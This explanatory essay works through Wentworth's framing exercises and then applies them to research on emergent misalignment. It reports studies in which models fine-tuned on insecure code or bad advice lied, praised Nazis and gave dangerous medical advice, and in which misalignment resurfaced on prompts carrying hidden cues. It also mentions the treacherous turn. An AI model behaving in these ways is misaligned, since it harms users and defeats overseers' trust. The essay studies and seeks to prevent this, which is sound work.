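The larger push has no lasting effect on the stable system but permanently changes the bistable one. Four pushes of 0.3, with time to recover in between, add up to 1.2 but have no lasting effect on either system. A steady force of 0.4 moves the stable system to −0.8, but only while the force is maintained. The same force moves the bistable system to the far side, where it stays after the force stops, provided the force lasted until the state had passed zero. So the stable frame favours changes that remain in place, while the bistable frame favours one big effort that can then stop.

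Korzekwa's flat, which drifts back to its usual mess after a weekend of cleaning, belongs in the middle column. Pattern, another participant in the first exercise, suggested an example for the right-hand column. People may pick up litter where there is little of it and leave it where there is a lot, so one thorough clean-up of a street could last, while clearing half of the litter might achieve nothing. Both kinds of system recover from a small disturbance, which is the usual sign of a stable equilibrium. Telling them apart requires a large disturbance or evidence that similar systems elsewhere have settled in a different state.

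### Semistable and dynamic equilibrium

The exercise on semistable equilibrium opens with the cliff race in *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to jump out loses. Jim Stark gets out in time, but Buzz Gunderson's jacket catches on the door handle and he goes over. The reader looks for a similar point of no return in a system, then asks how close the system is to it, which disturbances could carry the system across, and whether anything could bring it back. One can ignore small nudges when the system is on the safe side and far from that point.

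In symbols, d*x*/d*t* = *x*². A system that starts at −1 slowly approaches zero, reaching −0.1 after 9 time units and −0.01 after 99. One that starts at +0.1 accelerates away from zero and, in the model, reaches infinity after 10 time units.

Adding a term to the equation resolves most of the disagreement over whether such systems exist. *Bifurcations* explains that in d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x*², a negative *r* gives one stable and one unstable resting point, a positive *r* gives none, and the half-stable point exists only when *r* is exactly zero. Wentworth was therefore right that the exact case should hardly ever occur. But if *r* is 0.01, a system coming from far to the left takes about π/√*r*, or 31, time units to pass the place where the equilibrium would have been, and it spends most of that time close by. At 0.0001 it takes ten times as long. This supports DirectedEvolution's reply that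 we may often find a slow system near the point.

If *r* is −0.01, the system rests at −0.1, and a push of just over 0.2 will move it away permanently. One participant's example of a neutron star fits this version well. The star is stable because nuclear forces resist gravity, but with somewhat more compression, gravity overcomes them and the star collapses into a black hole. It seems best to read the frame as a stable state near a threshold, and to ask how far apart the two are.

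The frame can mislead people about exponential growth. Another participant offered as an example the early spread of Covid, which looked gradual until it was suddenly out of control. But a quantity that doubles every few days does so from the start, so there is no threshold to wait for. The point where its curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

Wentworth illustrates a dynamic equilibrium with a box of air, in which one can ignore where any particular molecule goes. He extends the frame to forecasts. He does not know on which days he will wash the dishes, but his forecast for 100 days from now is basically the same as his forecast for 101 days from now.

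Suppose that 1% of people with jobs lose them each month and 19% of people without jobs find one. The flows balance when the share out of work, *u*, satisfies 0.19*u* = 0.01(1 − *u*), which gives 5%. Monthly rates of 0.1% and 1.9% also give 5%, but an unemployed person then waits more than four years for a job on average, instead of about five months. A steady total is therefore poor evidence that little is happening or that what is happening is harmless. Flows that balance at one moment produce a stable equilibrium only if they also respond to deviations, so that a state with too few parts in it gains more than it loses.

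### Timescale separation and turnover time

Wentworth gives two examples of timescale separation. A piece of iron in the ocean will eventually rust through, but not while a swimmer is passing it. When someone pushes a wheelbarrow, the force travels through it as a compression wave, which settles within a fraction of a second. The question to ask about any equilibrium is how long the system takes to reach it.

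For systems that close the gap exponentially, he suggests measuring by the half-life, the time it takes to close half of the gap. In the equation for stable equilibrium, this is 0.693/*k*. If the half-life is 10 days, 93% of the gap remains after one day, so "constant" is a fair approximation. After 100 days, less than a thousandth remains, so "settled" is a good one. After 10 days, half the gap remains and neither approximation works, but someone who has learned to look for separate timescales may still be tempted to pick one.

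The speed of recovery can also change. In the bistable system above, small disturbances near −1 die away at a rate of 2 with no outside force. With a force of 0.3, the resting point moves to −0.79 and the rate drops to about 0.86. The rate approaches zero as the force nears 0.385. Someone who measured the recovery time long ago could keep assuming that the system is always settled just as that assumption becomes unsafe. But slower recovery may also be a warning that the resting state is about to disappear.

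Turnover time applies to systems whose many parts are replaced, or change state, more or less independently. It gives a rough idea of how long such a system needs to recover from a shock. Cells continually break down their proteins and build new ones, so if a pulse of radiation damages many of them, the proportion of damaged proteins should return to normal in about the time a protein usually lasts. For a steady stock, the standard estimate is the earlier sum for red blood cells, rearranged:

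turnover time = stock ÷ flow.

A warehouse with 10,000 items that replaces 500 a day has a turnover time of 20 days. One participant calculated a turnover time of about four years for Lake Constance, which holds 48 cubic kilometres of water and takes in 370 cubic metres a second.

How many of the original items remain after 20 days depends on the order in which the warehouse replaces them. If it replaces items at random, about 37% of the original ones are still there on day 20, and 5% on day 60. If it always replaces the oldest first, none remain after day 20. For the estimate to hold, the parts must also change independently. A participant gave the example of students in a school year, who turn over annually but all leave together, so a shock to the class could last until July and then disappear at once. In the box of air, colliding molecules push each other around, and pressures even out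 faster than single molecules cross the box. Wentworth also allows that a damaged cell may speed up its repairs or lose some of its repair machinery, but he expects the estimate to remain accurate enough to tell whether recovery takes milliseconds, minutes or months.

### Incentives and selection incentives

India's government announces guaranteed prices for certain crops and buys any that meet a minimum quality. Farmers gain nothing from exceeding the minimum, so some with better crops mix gravel into them. Suppose the government allows 3% foreign matter and a farmer has 100 kilograms of grain with 1% in it. She can add about two kilograms of gravel and still pass, and the government will pay her for 102 kilograms.

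The exercise on incentives uses this case, though not these numbers. An incentive exists when something wants a resource and can get more of it by acting one way than another. The questions are which actions the reward favours and which unintended actions would earn it. Here one can ignore what the people who set the reward hoped for. The frame misleads when nobody notices the reward, when nobody can act on it, or when people care more about something else.

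A selection incentive exists wherever some process keeps, copies or promotes things by a criterion, even if no one wants or tries to meet it. In Wentworth's example, many salespeople sell little and soon leave, while those who exaggerate a product's merits sell more and stay, even if they believe everything they say.

Suppose a firm has 100 salespeople. Half sincerely overrate the product, half describe it accurately, and none of them ever changes. Each year 20% of the first type and 60% of the second leave, and the firm replaces them with equal numbers of each type. After one year, 40 of the original overraters and 20 of the accurate salespeople remain, and the 40 recruits bring the totals to 60 and 40. The number who overrate the product rises to 66 the next year, then to about 70, and levels off at 75. The staff are then in dynamic equilibrium, with 15 people of each type leaving and 15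 of each type arriving every year. People who overrate the product have gone from half to three quarters of the staff, although nobody exaggerated to earn a commission, the firm hired without bias, and everyone meant to be honest.

The firm can't expect a bonus for accuracy to change how its staff behave, because they already think they are accurate. It has to change who leaves or whom it hires. If both types left at the same rate, the share would drift back to half without anybody changing their mind.

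The main thing to ignore is intention, and the main question is how the criterion differs from what the people involved want. Selection requires lasting differences, because no type could spread if each salesperson were optimistic one month and sober the next. Selection also needs time, in this case a few rounds of departures. Many real cases involve both selection and incentives. In the example that opens the exercise, readers choose forum posts by their scores, which selects among posts but also encourages writers to chase scores.

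### Comparative advantage and dynamic programming

Comparative advantage usually comes up in discussions of trade between countries. Wentworth presents it as a frame for any problem with several goals and several parts that one can adjust more or less independently. In his example, a fruit company has two orchards. Xenia can grow one more unit of apples by giving up half a unit of bananas, while Yuma has to give up a whole unit. If Xenia grows one more unit of apples and Yuma one fewer, the company has as many apples as before and half a unit more bananas.

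The question is at what ratio each part can trade one goal against another. If two parts have different ratios, the system can do better on one goal without doing worse on the others, unless a part has already specialised as far as it can. It doesn't matter which orchard is better overall. The same reasoning works for a car, where the air conditioner and the engine both contribute to noise and cost. If the engine is cheaper to quieten, the designers can let the air conditioner be a little louder and cheaper and spend some of the savings on the engine. This doesn't require anyone to want anything. The gains end when all the ratios are equal, and Wentworth calls those shared ratios prices.

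Commenters pointed out some limits of the frame. One noted that the company doesn't need it if each extra unit of fruit is always worth the same. At a dollar a unit for apples and $1.50 for bananas, Xenia earns more from apples and Yuma from bananas, and each can work this out without knowing about the other. Comparing orchards matters more when the company needs a certain mix. DirectedEvolution thought that market size does more than comparative advantage to make specialisation possible. The frame also uses present ratios, but people get better at what they practise, so a junior researcher who does whatever she is relatively best at today may end up with the work that teaches her least. In a real car, the parts are only partly independent, since a heavier engine needs a stronger body.

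Dynamic programming is for decisions made in stages, where each choice determines which choices come next. In the exercise, a driver going from Miami to Boston through a network of cities finds the shortest route by working backward from Boston. From city F, she can drive 150 miles to G, which is 430 miles from Boston, or 200 miles to H, which is 400 miles from Boston. The totals are 580 and 600, so she writes 580 next to F and rules out going from F to H. Working back to Miami, she finds a route of 1,080 miles, while the one along the top of the map is 1,420.

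The exercise does all this without the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which in this case is

*V*(*s*) = min [*d*(*s*, *s*′) + *V*(*s*′)], with *V*(Boston) = 0.

*V*(*s*) is the shortest distance from city *s* to Boston, *d*(*s*, *s*′) is the length of the road to a neighbouring city *s*′, and the driver takes the minimum over the neighbours she could go to next. The notes *Dynamic Programming* describe the method as splitting a problem into ordered sub-problems and remembering the answers. They add that Bellman chose the name in the 1950s largely because it would sound good to the Air Force, which funded his research. Remembering answers saves a lot of work. With ten stages of two cities each, and roads from each city to both cities in the next stage, there are 1,024 routes but only 40 roads to consider.

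The frame raises the question of the best possible result from each position onwards. It lets one ignore how one got there, which is safe only if the description of the position contains everything that matters. If the driver reaches F with an almost empty tank, and the only petrol station is on the road to H, then 580 is the wrong number. She has to treat "F with little fuel" and "F with a full tank" as different positions, and a few more such details soon create too many positions to calculate. Another course's notes, also called *Dynamic Programming*, point out that the method requires complete knowledge of the decision process. People facing a new problem rarely have that knowledge.

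Dynamic programming is also easy to confuse with ordinary planning. One participant divided a degree into classes, the classes into assignments and the assignments into calculations, but suspected that something was missing, because in dynamic programming the sub-problems resemble the main one. Another reader described the method as recursion (solving a problem by solving smaller versions of it) plus a memory for earlier answers. The degree example involves no choice between routes and reuses no answers, so the frame adds nothing to a list of tasks.

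### General factor

Ageing weakens muscles, dulls the senses, lowers resistance to germs and raises the risk of cancer. The LessWrong user tailcalled, who wrote this exercise in February 2022, calls such a shared cause a general factor. The idea should come to mind when many related measurements rise and fall together, or when something seems more important than any one of its effects can explain. The best-known example is *g*, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

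The standard one-factor model, which the post leaves out, is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ.

Each measurement *x*ᵢ is the factor *f* multiplied by a loading λᵢ, plus something specific to that measurement. If all the quantities have a variance of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two measurements is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore give correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

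The most useful question is whether an intervention acts on the factor or only on some of its effects. Suppose ten measurements each have a loading of 0.6. Raising the factor by one unit raises all ten by 0.6, but raising one measurement directly by 0.6 leaves the other nine unchanged and raises the average of all ten by only 0.06. Tailcalled applies this to the claim that exercise reverses ageing, arguing that exercise mainly improves the systems it uses, such as the muscles and the heart, so it treats symptoms. The distinction hardly matters for prediction. The average of those ten measurements has a correlation of 0.92 with the factor, so one can use it as a stand-in and ignore the peculiarities of each measurement.

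A set of correlations may come from several overlapping broad causes rather than a single one. The estimated factor is then a mixture of those causes and can mean different things in different groups. The idea of a general factor is also easy to stretch too far. One participant proposed reality as the general factor of all our observations, which excludes nothing and so cannot be checked.

The effects may also reinforce one another without any common cause. Tailcalled thinks people overestimate this reinforcement, and compares it to heat moving between the parts of an object outdoors, where the sun and the surroundings largely determine the object's overall temperature. Tailcalled concedes that the argument is weaker where a few parts have very large effects on the rest. The one-factor model can't distinguish mutual reinforcement from a common cause, because both can produce the same correlations.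 Changing one effect by itself is more informative, since the others should change only if the effects reinforce one another.

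## One alignment finding seen through several frames

A framing practicum starts with one frame and looks for several cases, but a researcher with one puzzling case can reverse it. The researcher takes a single finding, goes down the list of frames, and for each one that seems to fit, writes down the trigger, the question it raises, what it predicts and which experiment bears on the prediction. This still exercises only recognition, because the list supplies the frames. But it adds a pruning step that Wentworth's instructions leave out, which is needed because most of the eleven frames will fit almost anything if the participant describes it loosely enough.

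The worked example below was written as an illustration. Wentworth did not set it as an exercise, and the researchers whose experiments it uses were not working from his list. Their results were public before the example's predictions were written, so none of those predictions is a real forecast.

### The finding

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice.

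How often models give misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. In most of this work, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is still reasonably coherent.

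Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for teaching purposes.

The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, but this result is weaker than it looks because many of the test questions are about harm and safety, and a model could do badly on them just by applying what it had learned about medicine.

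### General factor

Many kinds of bad behaviour appear together after training on only one of them, which prompts the question of whether they have a common cause inside the model. While a model processes text, its state at each layer is a list of several thousand numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. If one direction causes emergent misalignment, it should appear in models trained on different bad data, and removing it should suppress the bad behaviour in all of them.

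Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model by subtracting one average of its internal states from another, then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Most similarities were above 0.8. But the datasets they compared all consisted of bad advice given in response to requests for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with data in other formats, using two open models with 32 billion parameters each.

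| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

In the one-factor model, medical and financial advice would each need a loading of about 0.88 to produce their similarity of 0.77, and insecure code would then have a loading between −0.05 and 0.2. A common factor may well underlie the advice datasets, but insecure code, the dataset Betley and colleagues used to discover the phenomenon, hardly loads on it.

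Li and colleagues also tried the intervention on Olmo, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is hard to reconcile with misalignment having the same cause in both models.

Several overlapping causes fit better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies ten internal features of GPT-4o that became more active after bad training and strongly control misalignment. The strongest, which the paper calls the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model examined. Yet amplifying it led the model to recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while amplifying a feature associated with sarcasm and satire did produce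 factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature in a well-behaved model could cause as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

The best evidence for a common cause comes from Nadaf, who looked for a small group of directions instead of one. He gave Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, identical answers twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as cautious. He used the differences between the model's two readings to find a group of four directions for each of four subjects, including code. These groups overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random groups of the same size. Blocking the shared directions during fine-tuning on bad data reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking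 random directions had no effect.

However, the same block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the learning itself, not just its spread to other subjects. Nadaf also used only one model. A smaller study, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), compared three fine-tuned versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and found that some of their components could partly substitute for each other. Overall, the frame seems partly right.

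### Bistability

Someone who reads about models that "snap" from good behaviour to bad may think of a marble going over a hump. They would then ask how hard a push it takes. They would also expect behaviour to change abruptly during training and to show hysteresis, meaning that the model's history affects where it ends up.

Results from 2025 supported the first prediction. Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models through the smallest possible add-on to their weights, which made the changes easy to follow. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that these models learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. But it also describes work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the training updates peaked in size. An abrupt change inside the model may therefore be a separate event from an abrupt change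 in what it writes.

Later results are mixed. In one run by Schreiber and Goldstein, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, showed almost no misalignment up to step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. By step 8 it had already learned 93% of the coding task, so stopping there would have avoided the problem with little loss of coding skill. With medical data, misalignment came much earlier, after 39% of the task on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike in the internal measurements of Qwen2.5-14B at around step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later rounds of training.

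The way researchers count misaligned answers can also create a jump. Suppose a model's average alignment score falls steadily by 10 points every 100 steps, individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 around that average, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. As the average goes from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20, the share of misaligned answers goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. This share rises sharply even though the average falls steadily. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero, which fits this explanation.

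Hysteresis is the better test, because a system with only one resting state can also change fast. Rao and colleagues trained their model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Forty good examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect, which suggested that the model's history had made it resistant. But the researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, bad advice misaligned the realigned model again.

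The frame also implies that there should be a second resting state, in which a model fits the bad data equally well but remains broadly aligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for one and did not find a convincing case. A few failed searches on a few models cannot rule it out, but the evidence so far supports a fast change more than a bistable one. The difference matters in practice because a developer who believed in a barrier between the two states would worry most about a single large dose of bad data and might ignore small ones.

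### Stable equilibrium

This frame compares an aligned model to a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which gravity pulls back after a push. A model's weights stay where training leaves them, so the frame fits only if ordinary, benign training plays the part of gravity. It then predicts that a little benign training on almost any subject will restore a misaligned model, and that the bad training will leave no lasting trace.

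Wang and colleagues confirmed the first half. They gave GPT-4o, already trained on insecure code, 35 more training steps with four examples in each. Misalignment fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code, and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice, which is unrelated to code. The 0.1% came from one ambiguous answer.

The second half had weaker support, even in their own data. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The speed of recovery is also in some doubt, because in their own experiments Rao and colleagues traced most of it to the length of the answers.

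More benign training did not solve this. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models returned to normal on one measure of their state, their answers to the standard questions. But when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the coding data, models could still be misaligned even after all 10,000 examples.

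It also isn't obvious which state is the resting one. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers tried to prevent emergent misalignment by restraining the internal features involved while the model trained on bad data. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when they continued training. It is better to think of ongoing bad training as tilting the bowl, which moves the resting point, than as poking the marble.

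This frame is only half right as a description of what happens, but it raised a good question. Anyone who claims that a model has recovered should say which behaviour recovered and under which prompts.

### Selection incentive

The trigger here is any change to the weights that makes the example answers more probable, because training keeps such changes regardless of what the developers intended. More than one change can meet this criterion. If the answers contain insecure code, a model can make them more probable by learning to write insecure code or by becoming careless about users in general. When the request makes insecure code a reasonable thing to write, becoming careless raises their probability by less. The frame therefore predicts that changing the request while keeping every answer the same will change what the model learns.

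A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a share *t* of the training answers has some trait, and the model already produces that trait with probability *p* in response to the same prompts. Under the usual training rule, which minimises the average of −log(probability) over the examples, the push on the log-odds of the trait is

push = *t* − *p*.

If every training answer is bad (*t* = 1) and the model would write such an answer 1% of the time before training, the push is 0.99. If an added instruction raises that rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.1, because the instruction already produces most of the behavior that training would have taught.

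In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. They then tested emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models kept the narrow habit. Schreiber and Goldstein report that broad misalignment in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%.

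To test whether any extra text would have helped, Tan and colleagues wrote two nearly identical instructions for the insecure-code data. Both described a model that writes code for users and is otherwise harmless, but one also mentioned that the code often has a subtle error. Only that instruction reduced misalignment, as the frame predicts.

A second paper on the technique, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), made the prediction quantitative by measuring how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training and using this to predict how much of the trait the model would acquire. The prediction covered an odd case in which an instruction brought out more of a trait than the training called for, and training then reduced the trait. The toy calculation gives the same result, because the push is negative when *p* is larger than *t*.

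The selection frame also helps explain the models that recovered only in part. A model can meet the criterion on the bad data by misbehaving everywhere or by misbehaving only when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Training on benign conversations selects against the first behavior, but not against the second if nothing in those conversations resembles the bad examples. Diluting bad data with good should therefore produce a model that misbehaves only on prompts like the bad examples.

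Dubiński and colleagues found this. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. None of the model's answers was misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 25% when the prompt asked for a Python string.

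Inoculation has the same weakness. Prompts that resemble the training instruction can bring the misalignment back, even if they mean the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues also revised the result of one of the original controls. After training on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 was misaligned when the test prompts contained cues from that training. The problem was smaller but still present when the model itself had written the training answers. That too agrees with the toy calculation, since a model's own answers are already probable and *p* starts close to *t*.

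Researchers have since tried an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every related cue raised misalignment, and a prompt that negated the instruction often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strength of a cue depends on how closely the model's internal state resembles its state under the training instruction. This resemblance predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did.

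Much of this explanation came after the results, but it leads to a testable prediction. Benign examples that carry the cue, such as harmless answers in the Python format, should remove misalignment that remains after thousands of ordinary conversations. If a few hundred of these examples did no better than the same number of ordinary conversations, that would cast serious doubt on the selection frame.

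### A frame that fits and predicts nothing

Dynamic equilibrium also fits emergent misalignment, at least as a verbal description. If you ask a misaligned model the same question many times, its answers vary between good and bad, but the share of bad ones stays about the same, much as in Wentworth's box of air.

The frame runs into trouble at the next step, when we ask about the flows. As with unemployment, fast and slow flows could produce the same share, but here no experiment could tell them apart, because the model generates each answer afresh and answers do not turn into one another. The frame would fit equally well if the share were 6% or zero. It does predict that the share will stay steady, but a die also lands on each face a steady share of the time, with no flows between faces.

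For each frame, a participant in the reverse exercise should also have to complete the sentence "I would drop this frame if I saw …" For the general factor, the answer might be unrelated directions in models trained on different data. For bistability, it might be a model whose history makes no difference. For dynamic equilibrium, no observation would complete the sentence. A frame can also be worth keeping if it raises a new question that leads to a measurement nobody would otherwise have made. Asking which prompts a model has recovered under meets this standard, but asking at what rate good answers turn into bad ones does not.

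Vagueness alone is no reason to reject a frame, because someone may be able to make it precise. The popular idea that bad training gives a model an "evil persona" sounds as vague as dynamic equilibrium, but Li and colleagues derived a prediction from it. If fine-tuning merely switches the model to an evil character, its bad answers should be spread across questions much as they are for a model instructed to be evil. They compared how evil each answer was with the question's distance from the training data, measured in the original model's internal states. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation was −0.75, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. For the same models with instructions to be evil, it was −0.08.

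This counts against a wholesale change of character, though not in every model. In Olmo the two correlations were almost the same, at −0.65 and −0.66. The persona frame may therefore still be right for some models, and it is falsifiable, unlike the dynamic equilibrium frame.

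## Exercises that ask for a frame nobody has supplied

A researcher can run a puzzling finding through eleven frames only because somebody has already written them down. Wentworth discussed where new frames come from in *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*. He knew of no systematic study that explains how people design frames, and he expected his own account, which relies on first principles and a few historical examples, to be very speculative.

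The account has two steps. The first is to find something you can safely ignore, and to show by experiment or proof that you can. The second is to find questions, or ways to divide the problem, that take advantage of this.

### Starting from what you can ignore

In Wentworth's example, a sled's speed depends on its weight, the slope and the two materials in contact. Early scientists find that their results become reproducible once they hold those four things fixed, and that nothing else then makes much difference.

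Variables like these are mediators, which means that everything else affects the speed only through them. A frosty night may well make the sled faster, but it does so by changing the surface of the hill, so anyone who knows the surface can forget about the weather. If *S* is the speed, *M* the four variables and *U* the rest of the universe, then

*P*(*S* | *M*, *U*) ≈ *P*(*S* | *M*).

In the second step, the scientists split the world into the sled's speed and everything else, with the four variables as the interface between them. The useful questions are then about these variables, such as how heavy the sled is and how steep the hill is. Wentworth thinks the search for mediators like these is the core problem of science, and that anyone with a reproducible experiment has found some. A frame is more useful if it has fewer and simpler mediators and if they account for more kinds of measurement.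 His model case, the gas with only three numbers worth knowing, does very well by this standard.

A theorem can serve the same purpose as an experiment. If certain conditions guarantee a result, anyone who wants the result can check those conditions and ignore everything else. Shannon's theorems let cable designers ignore speech in this way.

Wentworth also says how the method fails. Experimenters may have a hidden control, something that matters but that they never happened to vary, such as gravity. The textbook formula for a sled that starts from rest, with steady friction and no air resistance, shows how easily this happens:

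*v*² = 2*gd*(sin θ − μ cos θ).

*g* is the strength of gravity, *d* the length of the run, θ the angle and μ the friction between the two materials. On a 50-metre run at 20 degrees, with μ at 0.1, the sled reaches 15.6 metres per second. On the Moon it would reach only 6.3. The scientists' list includes neither *g* nor *d*, and if they did all their work on one hill, they had no reason to include them. Their list includes weight, which cancels out of the formula and matters only through complications such as air resistance. Including an unnecessary variable only gives them more to measure, but a missing one can make their predictions badly wrong.

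Theorems can have hidden conditions in the same way. Even a sound result may cover only something easy to measure, which people then pursue instead of what they wanted, as the engineer with the ore sled did.

Alignment research has had hidden controls too. The models trained on insecure code seemed to have recovered as long as the answer format stayed the same. As an exercise, a researcher could take any result she trusts, list what the experimenters held fixed, and ask which items nobody has changed.

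But Wentworth's method is mostly a way to check a frame. It doesn't explain why the scientists thought to try weight and angle in the first place. A researcher has to look for that in exercises other people have set.

### Another kind of feedback, another test for planning

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published *Alignment research exercises* in 2022. It has a few dozen problems, rated from one to three stars for difficulty, and is meant for readers who have taken an introductory course on alignment. Ngo had not tried to solve them all, so he warned that the ratings could be quite inaccurate. He also asked readers to keep asking themselves whether each exercise was useful, and why.

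Several of the exercises take a concept that researchers have already made precise and ask for a different way to do it. One of the easiest starts from a paper on how machines can learn what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of human feedback as a choice. The person picks from a set of options, which may be only implicit, and tends to pick options that lead to better behaviour by the robot. A grounding function says what behaviour each option corresponds to. If *r* is the reward, a score for how good a behaviour is, and ψ is the grounding function, the probability that the person picks option *c* from the choice set *C* is

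*P*(*c*) = exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*, and a larger β means a more reliable chooser.

Suppose someone switches a robot off. The person's choice set is "switch it off" and "do nothing". Doing nothing corresponds to the robot carrying out its plan, and switching it off corresponds to the robot staying where it is from then on. The robot can therefore infer that the person thought staying still was better than its plan.

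Ngo asks the reader to think of another type of feedback and give its choice set and grounding function. Jeon and colleagues answer with a case where a person watches the robot and picks the best stretch of its behavior of a given length. The choice set is every stretch of that length, and the grounding function maps each stretch to itself.

The button that asks a chatbot to write its answer again would also work. The choice set is "keep this answer" and "try again". The first corresponds to the answer on the screen, and the second to a random new one. Suppose the answer on the screen is long, and the chatbot assigns equal probability to the user wanting long or short answers. An answer of the right length is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, β is 2, and half of all new answers are short. Trying again is then worth 0.5 to either kind of user. The formula gives a 73% chance of pressing the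 button for a user who wants short answers, and 27% for one who wants long answers. If the user presses it, the chatbot should now assign a 73% probability to this user wanting short answers.

Now suppose the chatbot only ever writes long answers. A new answer is then worth exactly as much as the old one, so both kinds of user press the button half the time, and the chatbot learns nothing. That conclusion is wrong if the user doesn't know the chatbot always writes long answers, so the grounding function should use the answer the user expects rather than the one the chatbot would give. Jeon and colleagues make a similar correction to their account of praise and punishment, because experiments have found that people judge a robot's performance against their expectations.

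This is a good exercise because the participant has to say what the person could have done instead in order to fill in the two blanks. Other people can then point out errors, for instance that the user could have closed the window or rewritten the question. Working out the formalism similarly helped its inventors notice that a person who can give several kinds of feedback also reveals something by choosing one kind over another. Still, the paper supplies the frame, and the participant only has to find a new case for it, as in Wentworth's practicum.

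Other exercises on the list offer fewer hints. In one, Ngo describes two ways to tell whether a neural network plans ahead. Researchers gave a network more time to compute before acting and checked whether it performed better, and the makers of AlphaGo compared the Go program with and without its search through future moves. The reader has to come up with another test.

One possible test is to block a corridor near the end of the network's usual route through a maze and see whether its first step changes. A network that only reacts to what is close by will walk all the way to the barrier before turning back. The result can differ from that of the extra-time test. A network that works out its whole route at once would pass the maze test without gaining anything from more time, while another might use the extra time to see the maze more clearly and still not plan. The participant now has two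 ideas of what planning is, one about using time and one about responding to distant consequences. A researcher would look for different things under each idea, so the participant is close to producing a new frame.

Ngo also asks for another measure of how far a network divides into clusters, another bias that could mislead a machine about what people want, and a description of what the world would look like if a popular hypothesis about neural networks were false.

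### Inherited concepts

One reader of *Alignment research exercises* particularly liked these questions. The reader thought *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, might have done more harm than good, because it introduced many ways of specifying problems that were then hard to think around. The reader's examples included the book's division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality types, and the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

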